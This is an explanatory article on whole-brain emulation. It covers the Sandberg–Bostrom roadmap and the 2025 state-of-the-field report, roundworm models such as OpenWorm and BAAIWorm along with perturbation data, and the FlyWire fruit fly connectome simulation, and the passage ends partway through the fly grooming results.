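# Pathways to Whole-Brain Emulation and the Research That Advances Them Incidentally

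## What whole-brain emulation is and what it would require

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed computer model of one entire brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does and for the same internal reasons. In the usual proposal, popularly called "uploading", researchers would scan the structure of a particular brain and build the model from the scan. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, even a roundworm with about 300 neurons.

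Two documents supply most of the field's vocabulary. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap after a May 2007 workshop held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. It covers five organisms (roundworm, larval zebrafish, fruit fly, mouse and human) and the methods for recording, mapping and modelling brains. It leaves out ethics, consciousness and whether a personality would survive emulation.

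People want emulations for different reasons. Neuroscientists could read and alter every variable in an emulated brain. Clinicians hope to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness more quickly and cheaply than in living subjects. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) with a brain-like design to be easier to align with human values, and others want a backup copy of themselves.

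### Neurons, synapses and chemical signals

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends out its own. It receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called the axon. In mammals the outgoing signal is usually a spike, a voltage pulse of about a millisecond that occurs either in full or not at all. Most of the roundworm's neurons appear to vary their voltage smoothly instead. At a synapse, the contact point between two neurons, the sender releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) that makes the receiver more or less likely to spike.

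Learning and memory depend on synaptic plasticity, the way synapses change with use. Some of these changes fade within a fraction of a second, while others last. Whether a lasting change strengthens or weakens a synapse can depend on which of its two neurons fired first, to within five milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without any synaptic change would resemble a severely confused person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories.

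Neuromodulation is slower and more diffuse. Substances such as dopamine spread through the tissue and alter how whole groups of neurons respond, often outside the synaptic wiring. According to the roadmap, about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators were known in 2008, and an emulation would probably have to model all the modulatory interactions because they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness.

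### Emulation against simulation

The terms "simulation" and "emulation" come from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the terms to brains. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them.

They also give the distinction in symbols. Let a brain have the state x(t) at time t, receive the input I and produce the output O(t), so that

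x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is too strict for real brains because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, in which case the smallest initial difference grows until the model and the original diverge. The roadmap therefore allows a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done.

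Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds too little information to determine the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

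The same objection applies to far richer records. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a recording of everything a person senses and does over a lifetime would contain fewer than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, so the recording would provide at most about two bits per synapse to determine both its strength and which neurons it connects.

For practical use, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, list what a model needs in order to count as a "minimal brain emulation":

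- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate wiring diagram, down to single synapses, constrains it.
- It distinguishes types of cell.
- It represents each neuron at least as a point neuron, a unit without shape that adds up its inputs and fires.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes.

Meeting these criteria does not make a model accurate. The authors treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by comparing the model's predictions with data from the animal. Their threshold for "whole brain" is 90% of neurons in one edition and 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume in the other.

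The list omits plasticity and neuromodulation, so a model that cannot learn could still pass. Schons, who co-wrote the report, argues in a companion essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, that any viable emulation must also include wiring that changes with activity, modulatory systems such as hormones, and some cells other than neurons. He says no existing model has all of these.

The roadmap grades success differently, by what the model achieves. The lowest levels, a complete scan and an inventory of parts, are milestones that are not yet emulations. A model with species-typical activity, such as a recognisable sleep state, ranks higher, and one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species ranks higher still. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and personal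 identity as further criteria but decline to examine them. The step from species to individual matters in practice because biologists often pool data from many animals, and a model built from pooled data does not represent any particular animal's brain.

### Recording, mapping and running

The 2008 plan was to scan a brain, translate the scan into software, and run the software. This relied on inferring each cell's properties from the images, which the plan described as the hardest and least understood problem in interpreting a scan. The 2025 report adds recording living brains as a separate capability.

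Two kinds of instrument can record single neurons. Electrodes in the tissue record spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells at a time. In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons that carry an added gene for a protein that glows when the cell is active. This method can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but usually too slowly to separate the spikes. Scanners that work from outside the skull cover the whole brain but cannot resolve single neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the most complete recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the roundworm's neurons.

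Modellers use some recordings to set a model's parameters and keep others to test it. Passive recording often cannot determine the parameters, because a neuron model can produce the same activity under quite different settings. Perturbation experiments rule out some of these settings. In optogenetics, for instance, experimenters use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and observe how the others respond.

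Mapping the structure destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people proofread the result. The product is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm and the fruit fly, but mapping a whole mammalian brain is still too expensive.

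Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells well but reveals little about their chemistry, including the receptors in a synapse and the ion channels in a membrane. These help determine how strongly the synapse acts and how readily the neuron fires. The roadmap gives the example of "silent" synapses, which transmit nothing until stimulation activates them but look just like working synapses in electron micrographs. Expansion microscopy may fill part of this gap. It swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it preserves molecular labels.

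The running model is a very large set of equations. The simplest neuron models add up their inputs and emit a spike when the total reaches a threshold. More detailed models, based on Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 work, track the currents through ion channels. Schons estimates that even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters or more.

The model also needs a body. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain emulator that sends motor signals to a simulated body in a simulated environment and receives sensations back. A robot could replace the simulated body. They considered this essential for any long-running emulation, since people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. The original spinal cord may also have to be emulated, because it holds learned control of movement, and a brain emulation with a generic cord might start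 out practically paralysed.

Large brains will strain computer memory, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary sheet for the report, describes the amount and quality of experimental data as the main barrier. Work on small animals supports this view, since one graphics processor can now run a simplified nervous system the size of an insect's, but there is still no faithful emulation of the worm.

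### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scale from John Fiala, a participant in the workshop. Levels 4 through 10 each include everything in the previous level.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Abstract functions, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as modules, with species-typical links |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
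| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing properties and changing synaptic states |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within parts of cells |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have assembled |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the assemblies sit inside the cell |
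| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A level 1 model needs little computation, but building one requires a deep understanding of what each part of the brain does. Near the bottom of the scale, the modeller needs to understand only physics and chemistry, but the model requires impossible amounts of data and computation. Emulation uses the levels in between, on the hypothesis that one can copy a brain from its parts and their local rules without understanding the whole.

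The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was levels 4 to 6, with a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. The roadmap lists thirteen participants, so the poll reflects only the informed opinion of a small group.

Whether any level of detail suffices depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that we can predict a system's behavior at one scale without tracking the smaller scales. We can predict a computer's logic operations without following its electric currents, but we can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because they keep altering the large flow. If brains have scale separation at some level, a model at that level can be an emulation. If no such level exists, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation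 is infeasible.

Biological evidence is mixed on how much detail an emulation would need. Stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's sensory decision, and dendrites perform computations that a point-neuron model omits. On the other hand, many of the roughly 200 chemicals involved in synaptic plasticity may serve the same few functions, which a handful of variables per synapse could describe.

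Experiments could decide between these possibilities, though theory does not. A researcher can model the same piece of tissue at several levels of detail and see at which level the model stops reproducing the tissue's behavior. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) would also use functional tests to decide how much detail to keep. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question unresolved, and they would answer it first in worms, larval fish and flies, where one laboratory could collect all the relevant data from the same individual.

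### The size of the problem

Neuron counts give a first idea of how much larger a human brain is than a worm's. The figure for the fly comes from *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, which describes a map of one adult female's brain, and the figure for the fish comes from *Zebrafish brain atlases*. The usual human figure of 86 billion is less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to four male brains. A second laboratory used the same method on five female brains and found an average of about 67 billion. Goriely concludes that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion.

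| Animal | Neurons | Compared with the worm | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 1 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 330 times | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly (adult) | 139,255 | 460 times | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 230,000 times | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion (61–99 billion) | 285 million times | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

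The uncertainty about the human neuron count hardly matters here, because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Difficulty also doesn't follow neuron counts exactly. Fly neurons, for example, are much finer than mouse neurons and need sharper images.

### Routes to an emulation

Both documents favour scanning a dead brain destructively and then simulating it. Each step has at least a small-scale precedent. Researchers can record activity in an animal's living brain and then map the same brain. In a human brain, they could record only a tiny sample of the cells and would have to infer the behaviour of the rest from structure and molecular labels.

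Another approach would leave the person alive and infer the model from measurements of the working brain. The roadmap considered magnetic resonance imaging the only non-invasive method that might be possible even in principle, but the diffusion of water in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, more than a thousand times coarser than the 5 nanometres the workshop asked for. Recording the activity of every neuron would require far more data than current methods can collect. Schons estimates that a full human recording would need 17.2 trillion data points a second, while today's best optical methods sample about a million cells some 20 times a second. Models fitted to partial recordings can still predict a good deal, but they do not recover the wiring that produced the activity.

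Preservation allows a delay between the steps of the destructive route. Somebody fixes or freezes a brain now, and others scan it later if the technology ever arrives. The tissue can be stored until then, but neural activity can be recorded only while the brain is alive. Unless somebody recorded it before preservation, no activity data will ever exist for that brain. Emulating it would then depend on whether the preserved structure and molecules are enough to work out how each neuron behaved.

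Gradual replacement is entirely hypothetical. Surgeons or tiny machines would replace the brain piece by piece with artificial devices, each interacting with its neighbours as the lost piece did, until only devices remained. The idea appeals to people who fear that a scanned copy would not be them, though the philosopher John Searle has argued that consciousness would fade during the process. Replacement would require a correct model of every piece, so researchers would still have to work out how much detail the models need. It would also require devices that measure living tissue as it changes and connect to it at a scale below a micrometre, without interrupting its function. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that anyone with such tools could scan a brain by taking it apart, so they doubt that replacement would come first.

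### Research that helps without meaning to

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They doubt that the total exceeds 5,000 even when it includes people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. They admit that the numbers are hard to estimate, and they hope the field's small size will attract recruits. Even if the estimates are off by several-fold, most of the necessary tools would still have to come from people with other aims.

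Incidental research produces data, tools or models that bring emulation closer, although its funders paid for it for another reason. A project counts as incidental if it would exist even if nobody wanted emulation. Graphics processors easily meet this test, and so does a wiring map that biologists commission to learn how flies see. A company that sets out to upload a fly does not, even if its software later proves useful in medicine. The test applies to projects rather than people, since a scientist working under an epilepsy grant may privately hope for emulation.

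Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies similarly in 2008. Mass markets drive the development of computers, virtual environments and much simulation software. Research budgets and niche uses drive microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience, which get less money and are interrupted more often. They considered a third group fairly specific to emulation: handling large numbers of tissue blocks, scanning at high volume, inferring function from images, and identifying cells and synapses automatically. They expected this group to need the most support and to be the hardest to forecast.

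Some of the capabilities on that list have since proved useful for other purposes. The makers of the fly map used deep learning to trace its neurons automatically, and other researchers now use the map to study network statistics. Inferring function from images has advanced less. It requires activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine even structure and function in one animal as exceptionally rare.

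## The roundworm: a known wiring diagram without a faithful emulation

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long that lives roughly two weeks. Its hermaphrodites have 302 neurons, each named and recognisable from animal to animal. The worm forages, sleeps, avoids harm and learns to associate smells with food. Computing power is not the obstacle to emulating it.

### The 1986 map

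Biologists mapped the worm's wiring long before anyone had a practical plan for emulation. Sydney Brenner had begun studying its molecular and developmental biology, according to a history on the personal website web3.lu. Its small, nearly uniform nervous system made it a natural first target for a complete wiring diagram, which John White and colleagues published in 1986. The diagram contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that pass electrical current directly between cells.

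The project took 15 years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and was inadequate for the task, so the team traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed electron micrographs. The work cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million for the whole worm.

The team assembled the 1986 map from three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one adult male, so it does not represent any individual worm. The map also had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney et al., 2011) criticised earlier attempts to fill this gap by assuming that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the rest.

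Researchers have since made about ten connectomes from individual worms, covering both sexes and several stages of development. Neighbouring neurons touch in much the same places in every worm, but as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. Nobody yet knows whether a simulation has to reproduce these differences.

### What the wiring leaves open

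A modeller who starts from the connectome must still find out whether each synapse excites or inhibits its target. Gene expression gives clues, but they can be misleading. For example, the neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*).

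Strength and timing are also uncertain. Some newer connectomes include estimates of a synapse's strength based on the number of tissue slices it spans, which measures only its size. Researchers can measure how a neuron's ion channels shape its response with patch-clamp recording, in which they attach a fine glass pipette to a cell. But they must first cut open an immobilised worm, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time.

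Neuropeptides are a further difficulty because many, like other neuromodulators, bypass synapses and act on any nearby cell with a matching receptor. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite a large screen that found 461 matching peptide-receptor pairs. They found no simulation of the worm that accounts for neuropeptides.

### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, an international open-science project launched in 2011, is the best-known attempt to simulate the worm from the available data. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe its aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The software is modular so that contributors can replace individual parts as better data arrive. In an overview of the project, Sarma and colleagues (2018) describe its two main parts: c302, a framework for modelling the neurons, and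 Sibernetic, which simulates the soft body in fluid or gel.

The simulated worm can perform basic locomotion, but it does not find food by smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn. In the 2018 version, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not sense the effects of its movements. The modellers also had patch-clamp recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they had to use values from related channels in other species.

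In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) praise OpenWorm for making a start but think it could not have succeeded with the measurements then available. "Data was the limiting factor all along," they write. Films of crawling worms, like passive recordings of neurons, are consistent with too many different models to show how the neurons interact.

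### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team published in December 2024, builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model and adds the missing feedback from the environment. In *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the National Biomedical Imaging Center at Peking University says the model covers all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list expansion to the full network as future work. If they are right, BAAIWorm models about 45% of the worm's neurons, half of what their definition of "whole brain" requires.

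The team first built the neurons. They divided each cell into compartments less than two micrometres long and gave the cells 14 types of ion channel. They checked the models of five representative neurons against patch-clamp recordings. They assigned parameters to the other neurons according to functional group, so the electrical properties of most cells are inferred.

Next they connected the neurons and used an optimisation procedure to adjust quantities such as connection weights until the model's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. They measured the resemblance by comparing correlations between neurons, which show how closely the activity of each pair rises and falls together. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The procedure did not strictly enforce what biologists know about each neuron's transmitter, so a fitted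 connection can differ from the real one and still help to reproduce the correlations.

The body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra and 96 muscles, with simplified equations for thrust and drag in the surrounding fluid. The simulated worm senses a gradient of food concentration, its neurons respond and drive the muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. As this repeats, the worm zigzags towards the food. Removing either the synapses and gap junctions or the fine branches of the neurons disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement.

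BAAIWorm's main achievement is this closed loop, but one behaviour is a weak test of a nervous system, because many controllers unlike a worm's could also steer up a gradient. Neither published description of the model mentions a rule for changing the connection weights with experience. Without one, the synapses stay fixed after optimisation and the worm cannot learn through them. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls both OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable for their funding but describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate.

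### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues collected some of the causal data these models lacked. They needed a worm whose neurons would respond to one colour of light and show their activity under another, without the two interfering. *TWISP* (Sharma et al., 2023) describes the strain engineered for this purpose. Its neurons also carry coloured labels that help researchers identify them.

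The team immobilised each worm and aimed a laser at a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded calcium activity throughout the head. They repeated this every 30 seconds, usually on another randomly chosen neuron, for up to 40 minutes. By pooling data from 113 worms, they measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Each direction counts as a separate pair, since one neuron may affect another without being affected by it.

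About 6% of the pairs (1,310) passed a strict statistical test for a functional connection. This is a lower bound because many other pairs gave too few or too variable responses to classify, and the team had tested some of them only once. A functional connection can pass through intermediate neurons.

The team then tested how well anatomy could have predicted the results. They built a model from the connectome, using gene expression to estimate the sign of each connection and standard assumptions for timing, and stimulated its neurons in the same way. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly in the real worm. Across all pairs, however, the model's R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

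Wrong signs and strengths for the connections might have explained the failure, so the team fitted both to the measured responses, allowing only connections present in the anatomy. Agreement improved but remained poor. The team also tested 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and certain other transmitters outside synapses. The mutants' responses matched the anatomy somewhat better than those of normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, normal worms showed a response that the mutants lacked, which suggests that these neurons communicate without a wired connection. Some of these signals took less than a second, much faster than expected from neuropeptides, which are usually described as slow modulators.

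The atlas predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the connectome did. This is good evidence that an emulation would need functional measurements. However, the negative R² depends on the model as well as the anatomy, and a model with different assumptions about timing or nonlinearity might have done better. The engineered worms also crawled at only about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal animals, and their signalling may differ too.

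Modellers already use the atlas to test their simulations. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* lists it as primary data for validating the project's simulations. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers stimulated simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map they could compare with the measured one.

### A plan to measure every neuron

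Haspel and 36 co-authors, including the neuroengineer Ed Boyden, propose to extend such perturbation experiments to the whole nervous system. They want to learn each neuron's input-output function, a rule for calculating the neuron's activity from its internal state and the activity of the cells that influence it. The rule would include the effects of neuropeptides even if nobody had traced the chemistry. They compare this to simulating a microprocessor from the measured behaviour of its transistors.

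The atlas records responses to stimulating one neuron at a time, so it cannot show how a neuron combines its inputs. A neuron might not respond to neuron A or neuron B alone but respond when both are active. Experimenters would have to stimulate neurons in combination to detect this.

The researchers propose breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein. A flash over the whole animal would then activate a random handful of neurons, so there would be no need to aim a laser. A system of tiny channels would place ten paralysed worms at a time under a fast microscope, and software would identify the neurons from their coloured labels. The researchers would then use expansion microscopy to map the wiring and molecules of some of the same worms. Finally, they would combine the input-output functions into a model with a simulated body and environment.

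The number of trials depends mainly on how many neurons the experimenters stimulate together. The table assumes ten repeats of every combination, one worm tested at a time, and one stimulus every 30 seconds, the same pace as in the atlas.

| Neurons stimulated together | Combinations | Trials | Continuous running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 302 | 3,020 | 25 hours |
| Two | 45,451 | 454,510 | 158 days |
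| Three | 4,545,100 | about 45 million | 43 years |

Haspel and colleagues give about 90,000 pairs of neurons, counting A with B and B with A separately. That would be correct if the order of stimulation mattered, and testing the pairs would then take twice as long. There are about 10⁹¹ possible combinations of neurons, far too many to test, so the plan depends on pairs and a sample of larger groups being enough to infer the rest.

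The paper estimates that one setup could process 50,000 worms a year, which it says would clearly be enough to test all the pairs. Random labelling makes that less certain. If every neuron has an independent 1-in-150 chance of carrying the protein, a given pair would carry it together in only about two of the 50,000 worms on average, and about 11% of pairs would never carry it together. Only about a quarter of pairs would have even one worm in which only those two neurons responded to the light. The analysts would have to separate the effects statistically or run several setups in parallel. Testing all the pairs still looks feasible, but testing them in different internal states would multiply the number of trials.

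Success would mean that a thousand varied virtual worms reacted to any stimulation as a thousand real ones do. The paper's minimum list of behaviours includes only those that recordings of a few minutes can capture, which excludes learning. A model that met this minimum would predict the worm's behaviour from moment to moment but would not show how experience changes it.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

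Nobody appears to have carried out the full programme. Zanichelli and colleagues found no public budget for it in 2025 and no dedicated organisation working on worm emulation. Recent progress has come mostly as separate datasets and tools.

Boyden's laboratory at MIT is working on several of the missing parts. *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data*, one of the laboratory's listed projects, converts recordings from about 900 worms and 250 identified neurons to a common format. Davy Deng, a doctoral student there, wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal during behaviour. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, he argues that the failure to emulate the worm from its wiring shows that wiring alone does not hold enough information.

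The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay hosted on the laboratory's website, argues that tools for mapping, stimulating and recording already operate at the scale of the worm's entire nervous system. The tools may work at that scale, but the data do not yet cover it. A leading set of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 150 head neurons at 1.7 images a second, in 16-minute sessions.

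Other laboratories have added data for their own purposes. *Whole-brain calcium imaging in freely-moving C. elegans during aversive copper boundary encounters* (version released April 2026) records neural activity in worms as they meet a chemical they avoid. In May 2026, a team at the California Institute of Technology released *Whole-organism spatial transcriptomics at single-cell resolution in C. elegans*, which maps gene expression across the whole worm. Both kinds of data could constrain a model, but they come from different animals.

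### The argument from the missing worm

Sceptics often cite the worm as evidence against emulation in general. In Schons's fair summary, they argue that emulating larger brains must be hopeless because there is still no convincing digital worm, even though the worm's wiring diagram has existed since 1986. The usual reply is that nobody collected the functional data and few people worked on the problem.

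The dates support the first half of the reply. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, the coloured labels for identifying neurons became available in 2021, and the signal propagation atlas followed in 2023. For most of the forty years, the experiments that Haspel and colleagues propose were impossible. The long failure is therefore evidence about what people can build from a wiring diagram and scattered recordings, and much weaker evidence about what they could build with the right measurements.

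Many laboratories study the worm, and their work produced nearly all the data described here, but money and staff for combining that work into one model have been scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues blame incompatible data formats and grants that fund narrow questions. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that a well-funded project would have succeeded.

The reply also creates a problem for larger brains, because if the worm needs causal recordings from nearly every neuron, a mammal may need them too. In a mammal, modellers would have to infer most of the function from structure, and the worm's connectome predicted function poorly. But function may be unusually hard to infer from structure in the worm. Randi and colleagues note that signalling by diffusion suits its tiny body and may be slower or weaker across a larger brain.

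So far, the lack of a faithful worm emulation is a good reason to doubt that wiring alone is enough, but only weak evidence against emulation in general. The case against emulation in general would be much stronger if researchers carried out the perturbation programme and the resulting model still failed to predict how worms respond to new stimuli.

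## The fruit fly: a public wiring map turned into a virtual animal

The adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, can fly, court a mate and form long-term memories. In October 2024 biologists published a wiring diagram of one female's whole brain and, on the same day, a working model built from it. They wanted to know how flies sense and move, so their contribution to brain emulation was incidental. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, attached the model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly.

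### FlyWire

The wiring diagram comes from FlyWire, an online project in which laboratories and volunteers correct neurons that software has traced. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million chemical synapses between them. The project started from electron microscope images that another team had made public. Fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they needed for their own studies, then teams at Princeton and Cambridge finished most of the rest with help from volunteers. The corrections took about 33 person-years.

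The project aimed to follow signals across the whole brain, from the senses to the neurons that control movement. Earlier maps could not show this because they covered only pieces of the brain.

The neurons' shapes are reliable, since proofreaders changed very little when they rechecked 826 neurons. The map's record of synapses is less complete. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the images, but the map includes fewer than half because many of the fine twigs that receive signals have not yet been traced to a neuron. The map also lacks gap junctions, which the images were not sharp enough to show. It includes a statistical prediction of which transmitter each neuron releases.

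### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a simulation to study feeding and grooming. They used an earlier snapshot of FlyWire with 127,400 neurons. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the cells missing from that snapshot were photoreceptors.

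Every neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, a point neuron that gradually loses the input it has accumulated. For neuron i,

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T_m

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

and each time a neuron j fires, gᵢ increases by wⱼᵢ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vᵢ | Voltage across the membrane of neuron i | Starts at −52 mV |
| gᵢ | Input from recent spikes that is still acting on neuron i | Starts at 0 mV |
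| V_rest | Voltage at rest, and again after a spike | −52 mV |
| V_threshold | Voltage at which the neuron fires | −45 mV |
| T_m | Membrane time constant: how slowly the voltage follows the input | 20 ms |
| τ | How quickly the input fades | 5 ms |
| wⱼᵢ | Number of synapses from j to i, times W_syn, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory | Differs by connection |
| W_syn | Weight of a single synapse | 0.275 mV |
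| T_dly | Delay between a spike and its effect on the next neuron | 1.8 ms |
| T_refractory | Pause after a spike, during which the voltage cannot change | 2.2 ms |

Suppose neuron j makes 80 excitatory synapses onto neuron i, so that w = 80 × 0.275 = 22 mV. Each time j fires, it adds 22 mV to g, which decays much faster than the voltage can respond, so a single spike raises the voltage of neuron i by at most about 3.5 mV. Neuron i fires when its voltage has risen by 7 mV. If j fires every 10 ms, i fires shortly after the third spike arrives.

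| Time after first input | Event | g | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | First input arrives | 22.0 mV | −52.0 mV |
| 10 ms | Second input arrives | 25.0 mV | −48.5 mV |
| 20 ms | Third input arrives | 25.4 mV | −46.0 mV |
| 21.2 ms | Neuron i reaches the threshold and fires | Resets to 0 | −45.0 mV, then −52.0 mV |

By the same arithmetic, j would need about 162 synapses onto a resting neuron to make it fire with one spike.

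Shiu and colleagues took the numbers in the first table from earlier studies of flies, except W_syn, which they chose so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a feeding motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. They assumed that neurons releasing GABA or glutamate inhibit their targets and that all others excite them. The model does not learn, and its neurons are silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them. Simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread.

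The model covers about 90% of the fly's neurons and comes close to what Zanichelli and colleagues call a "minimal brain emulation". Among their criteria, it is weakest on cell type, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

### Predictions about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment, the rostrum. The pathway from taste neuron to motor neuron suited the model because it lies entirely within the mapped brain.

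The team had tuned W_syn on MN9's response to sugar, so that response was not a prediction, but they did check that it depended on the real wiring. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 after they shuffled the weights at random.

Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. The model was less accurate at predicting which types are necessary for proboscis extension. Five of the ten were necessary in real flies, but silencing reduced MN9's firing in the model by more than 20% for only three of those five.

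The largest new test screened 106 cell types. For each type, the team used optogenetics to activate only those neurons in ten flies and watched whether the flies lifted the rostrum.

| | Flies lifted the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

One of the model's predictions contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that a group of taste neurons named after the receptor Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though too weakly to overcome a strong taste of sugar. When the team activated them in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to dilute sugar, but concentrated sugar still triggered the response. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response to both.

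The model also identified six cell types as necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them in real flies weakened that response.

Grooming was a more independent test, since the team had not tuned anything on it. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly excite aBN1, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups should excite it. Calcium imaging confirmed the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons suppress the signal from JO-F, but the team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

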